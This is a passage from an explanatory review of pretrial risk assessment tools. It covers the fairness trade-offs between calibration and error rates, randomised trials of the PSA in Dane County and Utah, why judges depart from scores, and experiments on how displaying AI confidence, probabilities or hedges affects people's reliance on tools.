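If y is 0.6 in both groups, x is 0.4 where the base rate is 50% and 0.1 where it is 20%. Both x and y can match across groups with different base rates only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly.

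### Judging the probability or the label

The criteria in this dispute apply to different outputs.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Output it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | How often people with the same probability reoffend | Probability |
| Balance | Average probability of those who reoffend, and of those who don't | Probability |
| Predictive parity (Northpointe) | Share of high-risk labels that are correct | Label |
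| Equal error rates (ProPublica) | False positive and false negative rates | Label |

A label's error rates depend on the threshold as well as on the tool. If ProPublica had counted only "high" as a prediction of reoffending, the same scores would have produced fewer false positives and more false negatives in both groups. Someone who objects to a label's error rates may therefore be objecting to the choice of threshold rather than to the probabilities.

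Northpointe's case is strongest from the judge's point of view, because a judge should not have to know a defendant's race to understand what "high risk" means. The cost rule also supports a single threshold. If wrongful detention is equally bad for everyone, the court should treat two people with the same risk alike. To equalise the false positive rates, the court would generally have to use a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate, so it would release some members of that group while detaining members of the other group who had the same risk.

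ProPublica's case is strongest from the point of view of a defendant who would not reoffend. A false positive harms that person, and in the example it is four times as likely in group A. The label is correct 60% of the time, but that does little to help someone wrongly labeled. The base rates come from arrests, so differences in policing may explain part of the difference between groups.

Calibration within groups also isn't enough to make a tool fair. Suppose a developer gives everyone their group's base rate as their probability, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The tool is perfectly calibrated in each group. But with a threshold of 0.4, it would label everyone in group A high risk and nobody in group B, without considering anything else about the individuals.

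Unequal false positive rates alone therefore don't prove that a tool is biased, and calibration alone doesn't prove that it is fair. Better prediction would reduce the conflict. If 90% of high-risk labels were correct and the tool missed only 10% of reoffenders, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and 2.5% instead of 40% and 10%. Current tools are far less accurate than that. It is easier to reduce the harm from false positives by making the consequences of a label milder. A false positive that leads to a text message does much less harm than one that leads to jail.

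Leaving race out of the formula doesn't avoid these problems. The PSA uses age but not race or gender, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones. They add that ignoring gender can lead a tool to overestimate women's risk.

Researchers can't always test for such differences. In New Mexico, 65% of the records didn't include race or ethnicity, so Severson and colleagues couldn't compare racial and ethnic groups. In Multnomah County, the AUC for new arrests was 0.65 for white defendants, 0.63 for black defendants and 0.68 for Hispanic defendants, so the scores ranked people about equally well within each group. The same score could still mean a different risk for each group.

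### Which tools are in use now?

The PSA is still spreading. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, along with many counties and cities, three of which started in 2026. But the list doesn't show which places have stopped. By December 2025, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts were using the PSA. *National Tools*, an undated count, lists dozens of counties using tools from Virginia and Ohio, but only 11 using COMPAS before trial. Multnomah County switched from a version of the Virginia tool to the PSA in June 2023 because staff didn't have time for the interviews the older tool required.

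The PSA's points did not change between the 2016 and 2020 documents, but its managers have clarified the rules for assigning them. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) specifies that the tool is for people aged 18 and older, and that a charge counts as pending if it was open at the time of the arrest. The 2016 version referred to the time of the offence.

New York City uses its own release assessment, which has eight factors. *Updating the Data* (2026), from the city's Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), announced in March that the agency had updated its figures for how often people return to court.

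Some places have withdrawn or restricted only part of a tool. Multnomah County does not show judges the violence flag. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) recommends that the county limit its use of the failure-to-appear score. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had promoted risk tools for years, withdrew its support for them altogether in 2020 because of their effects on racial inequality.

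## Do judges follow risk scores, and do their decisions improve?

Judges change some of their decisions when they receive risk scores, but there is little evidence that defendants then miss fewer hearings or commit fewer crimes. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The most reliable evidence comes from experiments in which judges see the scores of only some defendants, chosen at random, because the two groups of defendants are then alike on average.

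### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, held the first such trial of a modern risk tool from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and Imai and colleagues describe its design in a 2022 paper. Soon after an arrest, a judge (in fact a court commissioner) chose between a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant has to deposit before leaving jail. Court staff calculated PSA scores for every case, but they gave the judge a printout of the scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and prosecutors couldn't see the next one, so they couldn't steer a case into either group.

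In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record. The trial therefore measured what the PSA added to an ordinary hearing. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanor cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 cash bail and the defence for a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured the signature bond.

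The 2022 paper covers 1,891 people who had their first hearing in the first 12 months of the trial, with a year of follow-up for each.

| | Judge without PSA (943 people) | Judge with PSA (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent arrest | 5.2% | 6.3% |

All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. However, Imai and colleagues (2025) report that the judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw them. Since the overall share of signature bonds hardly changed, about 3 in 100 defendants must have moved from cash bail to a signature bond, and about 3 in 100 from a signature bond to cash bail.

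*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the whole trial after a two-year follow-up. Among defendants who scored 5 for risk of a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge did not. The share given bail of $500 or less was 30% with the PSA and 19% without it. Yet 28% of all defendants in the PSA group had a new arrest, compared with 27% in the other group. The researchers also found no significant differences in missed hearings, violent arrests, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

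They offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have separated risks well in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at fairly similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way under either decision, so the choice of bail would make no difference to their behaviour even if judges could predict it perfectly.

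Before these results were available, the county planned to print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

A judge can err by granting a signature bond to a defendant whom police later arrest again, or by setting cash bail for one who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Researchers can count only the first kind of mistake. The 2025 paper by Imai and colleagues shows that a randomised trial can still reveal whether the PSA makes the second kind more or less common.

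Call a defendant safe if they would have no new arrest on a signature bond. Chance decided which group each defendant was in, so the share of safe defendants should be the same in both. Each of them either got a signature bond, which the records show, or needlessly got cash bail, which the records don't show. If one group has more safe defendants with a signature bond, it must have equally many fewer with needless bail:

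change in needless bail = −(change in signature bonds without a new arrest)

The 2022 data provide an example.

| Share of all defendants | Without PSA | With PSA | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Needless cash bail | unknown | unknown | −0.7 |

The two kinds of mistake, weighted equally, fell by a little under 2 percentage points in total. The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would be false if, for example, the judge told defendants about their high scores and the warning kept some of them out of trouble.

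With 1,891 cases, the uncertainty is roughly 7 percentage points in either direction, so the data are consistent with anything from 9 fewer mistakes per 100 defendants to about 6 more. Imai and colleagues also found no significant change in their own analysis, which adjusts for defendants' characteristics and uses slightly updated data. This is evidence against a large improvement, but a small one could have gone undetected.

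### The tool without the judge

A judge decided bail for every defendant in the trial. When the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, nobody knows what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Imai and colleagues therefore calculate a best and a worst case for decisions made by the PSA alone, rather than a single figure.

They found that following the PSA alone would have led to needless bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. They could tell because the PSA was usually harsher than the judge. When it recommended cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond, the records show whether police arrested the defendant again. The researchers found no significant difference in how often the opposite mistake occurred, a signature bond that ends in a new arrest. By their estimate, the judge alone does better than the PSA alone if needless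 bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as that mistake. They tested ratios from 0.01 to 100, and below 1.78 the data don't show which does better.

They also looked at when a judge should see the PSA. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag, but this would prevent only about one mistake per 100 cases compared with never showing it.

The researchers then gave the language model Llama 3 the same information that the PSA uses and asked it to recommend bail or release. Its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions and would have imposed needless bail more often. The judge never saw them, so this comparison doesn't show how judges respond to text from a language model.

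### A second trial, in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar trial of the PSA in four Utah counties. Judges made their first decision from a file, without a hearing. Chance determined whether a defendant's file included the PSA. The data cover 9,855 people and include only each person's first arrest during the study.

In Utah, judges were usually harsher than the PSA recommended. The published figures imply that when the PSA recommended release without bail, judges released 20% of defendants without bail if they couldn't see the recommendation and 28% if they could. Across all cases, the share released without bail rose from about 18% to 24% when judges could see the PSA. About 16% of defendants whose judges couldn't see the PSA were arrested again within two years, compared with 17% of those whose judges could, a difference that could be due to chance.

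Dane County and Utah have different grids and judges, and the PSA moved some decisions towards bail in Dane County and more decisions towards release in Utah. A court therefore has to compare its grid with the decisions its judges already make to predict whether the PSA will increase or reduce the use of bail.

Whether the Utah decisions improved depends on how bad it is to impose bail. Judges imposed bail on fewer people, and arrests did not clearly rise. Imai and colleagues find that the greater the harm from bail itself, the wider the range of assumptions under which decisions made with the PSA are better. They argue that a score for the risk without bail isn't enough to make this judgement because, as in the example of lifts to court, it doesn't show how much bail would reduce the risk. They propose "triage scores" that would account for what happens under each decision, but they haven't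 built such a tool for courts.

To estimate what would have happened under other decisions, the study has to assume that its data cover everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because the study obtained the files that the judges read, including the police accounts of the arrests.

### Does the experiment change the judge?

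Both trials compare cases in which a judge saw the PSA with cases in which the judge didn't. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that this design can itself affect how judges respond to the PSA. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently may pay little attention to a printout that is available for only half of them.

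For example, suppose a judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases follows it in 40% of disagreements, but would follow it in 60% if it came with every case. If following it every time would add 10 bail decisions per 100 cases, the trial would measure an increase of 4, while full adoption would produce an increase of 6.

A trial can also overestimate a tool's effect. If a judge can deal with only so many warnings, a tool that calls many defendants high risk may lose its influence once it is used in every case. Judges may also stop trusting a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

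Imai and colleagues tested whether the PSA in earlier cases affected later decisions, and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test only rearranged the order of the cases. The judge still saw the PSA in about half of them, so the test could not detect a habit that depends on how often the judge sees it. Raji and Liu suggest giving some judges the PSA in every case and others in none. This would require many judges, because otherwise a difference between the groups could come from the judges themselves rather than the PSA. The Dane County study they examined had only one judge, they say.

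Their simulations, which use the Dane County data, show that the choice of design could greatly change the estimated effect for some groups. But they had to assume how judges respond, so the simulations show that such errors are possible, not that the trial made them.

### When whole courts adopted a tool

Most courts introduced risk tools without running an experiment. Researchers can still compare decisions from before and after the change. An advantage of this comparison is that judges had the tool in all eligible cases after the change.

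| Place and decision | Early effect | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, bail | Large change in bail decisions, small rise in releases | Judges returned towards their old habits |
| Virginia, felony sentencing | Longer sentences for high scores, shorter ones for low scores | Judges appeared to use the scores less |
| A large Texas county, bail | 8.5% less pretrial detention | Effect gone after two months |

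Albright explains that Kentucky judges could already see predictions of misconduct before June 2011. A new policy then added recommendations not to require money bail from defendants whose predicted risk was low enough. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases and found that the policy changed bail decisions much more than it changed who got out of jail. The two effects can differ because a defendant who can afford bail leaves jail either way. As more defendants were released, missed hearings and pretrial crime rose. She found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for different trends across the state.

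In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined Virginia's tool for felony sentencing. They found that judges took account of the scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges often gave young defendants shorter sentences, considering them less to blame, even though young defendants reoffend more often and so tend to have high scores. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac reported that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, even though the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants.

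The Texas county introduced its tool overnight, so economists could compare cases from just before and just after the change, when little else is likely to have changed. Judges granted 6.5% more bonds that required no money, and detention fell by 8.5%. These are relative changes, so if the county had been detaining 40 of every 100 defendants, it would now have detained about 37. Violent crime before trial did not rise, though there were weak signs of an increase in other crime.

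The comparison is less reliable for Kentucky and Virginia, because the researchers had to follow decisions over several years, when policing, charges and other policies could also have changed. But judges' use of the tool faded in all three places, and it would be a coincidence if unrelated changes had caused this each time.

### Which recommendations do judges reject?

Judges differ widely in how often they follow recommendations, which averages for a state or county don't show. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and area explained some of this variation, but half of it was unrelated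 to anything the researchers knew about the judge.

Judges who usually followed the tool's recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did. But the share of defendants who reoffended was the same for both groups, and racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool more often. If the judges who seldom followed it had been rejecting recommendations because they could spot dangerous defendants, their defendants should have reoffended less. RAND concludes that these judges could release more people without harming public safety. This is probably right if the two groups had similar defendants and worked under similar conditions, but judges who follow a tool may differ in other ways, such as how they supervise the people they release.

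In New York City, judges differ from the tool most when the charge is serious. The city's tool predicts only whether a defendant will return to court. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) gives these figures for 2021 to 2023:

| Charge | Tool recommended release without conditions | Judges ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% |
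| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% |

The tool's recommendations for violent and nonviolent felonies are almost the same, but judges treat the two very differently. They may be trying to prevent violence, which the tool doesn't predict. If so, their decisions have a different aim from the tool's, and a record of who came back to court can't show whether they achieved it. (In their 2022 paper, Imai and colleagues list New York among the states whose law tells judges to consider only the risk of a missed hearing.)

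Serious charges don't explain all of the disagreement. According to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025), judges agreed with the tool in 72% of nonviolent felony cases in the Bronx, but in only 39% to 43% of them in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that when the tool recommended release in a violent felony case, judges ordered it for 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants.

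The researchers link this gap to judges giving too much weight to factors that the tool had already counted, such as earlier convictions and unstable housing. Suppose an earlier warrant raises a defendant's estimated risk of missing court from 10% to 15%. A judge who sees the 15% and raises it by half again because of the warrant will treat the risk as about 22%. If one racial group has more such warrants, double counting will affect that group more often, even if the judge treats every warrant alike.

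Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found a racial gap in Kentucky too. Judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar risk. Judges in counties with more white residents also responded more to the new policy, so white defendants benefited more from it. A tool can therefore widen a racial gap even if it makes the same recommendation for everyone with the same score.

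In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimate that 90% of bail judges in a large American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking details of a case.

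### The gains that simulations promised

Much of the hope for risk tools came from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. They trained an algorithm on hundreds of thousands of arrests in New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to detain. They estimated that it could reduce crime, by which they mainly meant missed hearings, by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or detain up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

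The researchers also had to account for detained defendants, whose outcomes are unknown. To do so, they compared judges who differ in strictness but have similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The researchers start with the 90 and let the algorithm choose the 10 riskiest to detain. They know how all 90 behaved, so they can count how many of the remaining 80 missed court. If 8 of them did, compared with 12 of the 80 whom the strict judge released, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge while detaining the same number of people.

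No court has shown gains of this size. One reason is that judges follow only some of the advice. When the Dane County judge hadn't seen the PSA's recommendations, the judge's decisions differed from them in about 30% of cases. Showing the judge the recommendations eliminated fewer than one in five of these disagreements. If the gain shrank in proportion, a 24.7% reduction would become less than 5%. In Dane County, about 28% of defendants would then miss court instead of 29%. A trial with 1,891 people can reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 percentage points, so it would probably miss this improvement, though it would have had a good chance of detecting the full 24.7% reduction.

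Kleinberg and colleagues also tested a much more complex algorithm than the nine-factor PSA. In Dane County, following the PSA every time would have led to more needless bail than the judge's decisions did, so it would not have produced the simulated gains.

### Why do judges depart from the scores?

Judges may have information that the tool lacks. The Dane County judge heard about defendants' families and read accounts of the arrests, and imposed less needless bail than following the PSA would have. But a lenient judge would do well on this measure without any insight, because setting bail less often usually means setting less needless bail. The RAND results and those of Angelova and colleagues suggest that most judges' extra information doesn't improve their decisions when they depart from the tool. The Dane County judge may have been an exception, but that is hard to tell from one judge.

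Some departures from risk scores are mistakes only by the tool's standard. A Virginia judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence may know that young people reoffend more and still think they deserve less punishment. A more accurate score wouldn't change this judge's mind. Simulations that measure only crime and detention count such mercy as an error, so they overstate how much decisions could improve with better predictions. This objection applies more to sentencing than to bail, since bail law is mostly about what defendants will do while they wait for trial. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, found that judges were divided over using risk assessment at sentencing.

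Judges also have to defend their decisions. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the public may blame the judge, but nobody can identify a detained defendant who would have been harmless. Sino Esthappan interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025). The judges used scores selectively, often to justify punitive decisions. Scores helped them get through heavy caseloads, defend their decisions under public scrutiny, and reconcile their sometimes conflicting legal duties to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions. But the tools contain errors, so relying on them can also damage a judge's credibility.

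A recommendation can also protect lenient judges. In her later work on Kentucky, Albright separated the effect of the recommendations from that of the predictions, and found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient in borderline cases. She suggests that a mistaken release did less harm to a judge's reputation when the judge had followed official advice. This fits the results in Utah, where judges released more defendants without bail when they could see that the PSA recommended it. In both places, the recommendation may have made judges more willing to be lenient without changing their beliefs about the defendant.

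None of this explains why judges in Texas, Kentucky and Virginia responded to the tools at first and then responded less. They may have learned which scores they disagreed with, or they may have stopped paying attention. Reminders from the court could help with inattention but not with considered disagreement. A study of the Texas county that stopped after eight weeks would have reported that the tool reduced detention and missed the later change.

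## Does the form of an output change how people rely on it?

A judge who reads "high risk" may decide differently from one who reads "34%", but field studies of courts rarely compare the two. Researchers can compare them in experiments by showing the same prediction in different forms to randomly chosen groups. The form often changes how closely people follow a tool. Whether their decisions improve depends largely on how accurate the tool is and whether they can check it.

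### Measuring reliance

In a common study design, a participant gives an initial answer, sees the tool's advice and then gives a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible outcomes when only the initial answer or only the advice is right.

| Initial answer | Advice | Participant keeps the initial answer | Participant switches to the advice |
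|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the tool |

Suppose that in 10 cases a participant starts with the right answer and gets wrong advice, and she keeps her answer in 4. In another 30 cases she starts with a wrong answer and gets right advice, and she switches in 24. She correctly relies on herself in 40% of the first group and correctly relies on the tool in 80% of the second. Someone who always switched would score 0% and 100%, so researchers need both figures. When the initial answer and the advice agree, researchers can't tell whether the participant relied on the tool.

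If the answers are numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, describe as how far people adjust their estimate towards the tool's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a participant puts a defendant's risk at 20%, sees a score of 40% and settles on 35%, her weight of advice is 0.75. This measures how far she moved toward the score, but not whether she was right to move.

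In other experiments, people see the advice from the start, as they do with most real tools, and researchers measure only how often people agree with it. Some of that agreement would have occurred without the advice. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, 81% of final answers matched the tool's among people who saw its answers, compared with 58% among people who never saw them.

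People who agree with a tool more often don't necessarily make better decisions. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool makes ten yes-or-no recommendations and seven are right. The table shows four people who each follow seven of the recommendations.

| Right ones followed | Wrong ones followed | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones rejected | Final accuracy |
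|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 40% |

A person beats the tool only by rejecting more wrong recommendations than right ones. Someone who can't tell them apart and follows a share A of the recommendations at random has an expected accuracy of

A × 70% + (1 − A) × 30%.

Her accuracy is 58% if she follows seven in ten recommendations, and it reaches 70% only if she follows all of them. A display that only makes the tool more persuasive would therefore improve her accuracy but not her judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that two displays can have the same effect on accuracy for opposite reasons. With this tool, a person is correct 60% of the time if they follow 30% of the recommendations, all of them right, or if they follow 90% and reject only right ones.

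### A label with or without a confidence level

People respond to a tool's stated confidence even when it barely indicates whether the tool is right. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered alone and then saw advice from a simulated tool, which was right on ten puzzles and stated high, moderate or low confidence. On eight puzzles, its confidence was high when the advice was right or low when it was wrong. On seven it was the reverse, and on five it was moderate.

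The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence was high for right answers and low for wrong ones, and by 2 points when this pattern was reversed. People tended to accept wrong advice given with high confidence and reject right advice given with low confidence, although across the 20 puzzles high-confidence advice was hardly more likely to be right than low-confidence advice.

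No group saw the advice without a confidence level, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the confidence level would have been better. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same confidence levels, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap. The reversed confidence might do more harm to skilled people. In a pilot study, people working alone solved about 26% of the puzzles, so most participants would have answered wrongly even if the tool hadn't misled them.

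An earlier experiment did include a group that was not shown confidence levels. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked participants to predict whether someone's income was above a certain amount. According to Fregosi and colleagues, participants were more willing to follow the tool when its confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%, but their decisions did not become more accurate.

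These two results are compatible, because a tool's answer may be the better guess even when its stated confidence is low. Suppose a tool is right in 60% of the cases where it states 60% confidence, and a person working alone is right in 55% of them. If she responds to the low figure by using her own judgement, she will be right less often, even though the figure is perfectly calibrated. Displayed confidence helps only if the person does better than the tool in at least some of the cases where the tool's confidence is low.

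Cao and colleagues tested whether the format of the confidence figure matters, with their skin cancer network and 50 people untrained in diagnosis. One group saw only the network's label. The other groups also saw its confidence, as either a raw percentage, a corrected percentage or a corrected frequency. The network was right 80% of the time, and participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with its help. Only the frequency group switched to the network's answer more often when its confidence was higher.

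None of the formats clearly reduced over-reliance. When participants were right and the network was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 44% of cases without a confidence figure, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the corrected percentage and 57% with the frequency. Each figure comes from only 18 to 24 cases, so even large differences could be due to chance.

The frequency display changed the numbers as well as the format. For a confidence of 72%, people saw a statement that in 100 similar samples the network would call 72 benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The researchers got the second number by multiplying 100 by the confidence twice. For a confidence of 95% the second number would be about 90, and for 60% it would be 36, so the display made the gap between sure and unsure cases look much larger. That may be why people responded to it, and a plain "72 out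 of 100" might not have the same effect.

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou found that people sometimes did better when a tool appeared more confident than it was. If people ignore good advice at 70% confidence but follow it at 90%, displaying 90% will help them. This need not contradict the logic puzzle experiment, because an exaggerated figure can still be higher for the cases where the tool is more often right, whereas reversed confidence steers people towards the wrong answers. Exaggeration is still a problem for anyone who wants to apply the cost rule, which requires the true probability.

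### Probabilities for every option

A tool can also show a probability for each possible answer. Three sets of experiments compared this with showing the labels alone.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used picture puzzles with a missing panel to infer, and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) showed people photographs of plants and animals with a ranked list of six labels. One group also saw each label's probability as a number and a coloured bar. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) used blurred photographs of 16 kinds of object. Some participants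 saw only the tool's top label, while others saw all 16 labels in shades of green that were darker for higher probabilities.

| Task | People in the two groups | Accuracy of the tool's top label | Effect of adding probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles | 20 and 20 | 60% | No significant difference |
| LSAT questions | 20 and 20 | 60% | Accuracy 47.0% instead of 48.5% |
| Plants and animals | 99 and 102 | 59% | Accuracy 57% instead of 52% |
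| Blurred photographs, weak tool | 24 and 23 | Below people's | Odds of a right answer 23% lower |
| Blurred photographs, strong tool | 21 and 20 | Above people's | Odds of a right answer 14% higher |

With the last two effects, someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 64% of the time with the weak tool and 73% with the strong one. For a third tool, about as accurate as people, the probabilities made no significant difference. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the weak tool's probabilities misled people because they were the worst calibrated, but their experiment can't confirm this because the weak tool was also the least accurate. Their published analysis doesn't appear to allow for differences between individuals, which matter with about 20 people in a group.

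The LSAT results show that a display can improve one kind of reliance and worsen another. People who saw only the label accepted 62.5% of the tool's right answers and found the correct answer 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With probabilities, these figures were 55% and 35%. The tool was right on six of the ten questions, so overall accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points (0.6 × (−7.5) + 0.4 × 7.5 = −1.5). If the tool had been right on only four, the same changes would have raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

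Written explanations from ChatGPT-5 worked much better on the LSAT questions. People who saw them were right 72.5% of the time and were the only group to beat the tool. On the picture puzzles, explanations gave no significant benefit. People who read them corrected only 16% of the tool's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities, though this difference could be due to chance. Readers can check each step of an LSAT explanation against the text of the question, but a verbal account of a picture puzzle is probably harder to check. The advantage on the LSAT is large, but each group had only 20 people.

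Software may make better use of the same probabilities than people do. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the picture puzzles would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the tool's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and had otherwise kept the participant's answer. People who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves reached 60.5%. The researchers worked out this rule after the experiment, so the gain might be smaller with new participants.

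### Prediction sets and top guesses

A prediction set gives people several possible labels without their probabilities. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Dongping Zhang and colleagues compared such sets with the tool's top guess and with a fixed number of its top guesses. In a large online experiment, people labelling easy images did no better with prediction sets than with top guesses, and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage for images unlike those the tool had learned from, especially when they were short sets.

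*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* reports a more favourable result. People were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right label equally often. Unlike the length of a fixed-length list, the length of a prediction set indicates how hard the image was for the tool. But if an image is easy and the top guess is almost always right, readers hardly need this information, and a second label only gives them a chance to choose wrongly.

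### Uncertainty in words

In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no questions and could search the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. One group saw plain answers. For two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or from a general perspective ("It's not clear, but...").

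People who saw only plain answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the group that saw first-person hedges and 68% for the group that saw general ones. The improvement with general hedges could be due to chance. People without the tool were right 74% of the time, so even the best wording only brought accuracy back to about that level.

That harm depended heavily on how often the tool was wrong. Seeing its plain answers, rather than having no tool, raised people's accuracy from 78% to 89% on questions the tool got right and lowered it from 65% to 33% on questions the tool got wrong. If these effects held for other questions, the tool would have to be right more than about 75% of the time to improve people's accuracy overall.

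The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no sign of an error. The table shows how often people were right.

| | Tool right: plain / hedged answer | Tool wrong: plain / hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92% / 89% | 44% / 52% |
| General hedges | 95% / 83% | 33% / 48% |

Both kinds of hedge made people somewhat less accurate when the tool was right and more accurate when it was wrong. In the experiment, the benefit outweighed the harm because half of the tool's answers were wrong. By these estimates, hedges added at random would do more harm than good if the tool was right more than about 57% of the time for general hedges, or about 74% for first-person hedges. A tool that hedged mainly when it was wrong would do better, but as the tests of reasoning models showed, the wording of language models is a poor guide to their accuracy.

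Seeing some first-person hedges may also have made people more careful with the other answers. Participants who saw these hedges were right on about 74% of the questions where the answer had no hedge, compared with 64% in the group that never saw a hedge. This is some evidence against the worry that people will assume an answer is certain if it has no warning.

Useful warnings can make a tool less popular. People who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system at 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for plain answers. Participants in the logic puzzle experiment likewise rated advice as more useful when it came with high confidence. A company that chooses the wording users like most could therefore end up misleading them more.

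### Information or a recommendation

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reports an online experiment in which 35 medical providers from six health systems made treatment decisions for patients with traumatic injuries. They were more likely to decide correctly when the display combined information with a recommendation than when they had no AI support. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendation, because the display also gave providers information they otherwise lacked. Providers disagreed strongly about whether they wanted recommendations at all.

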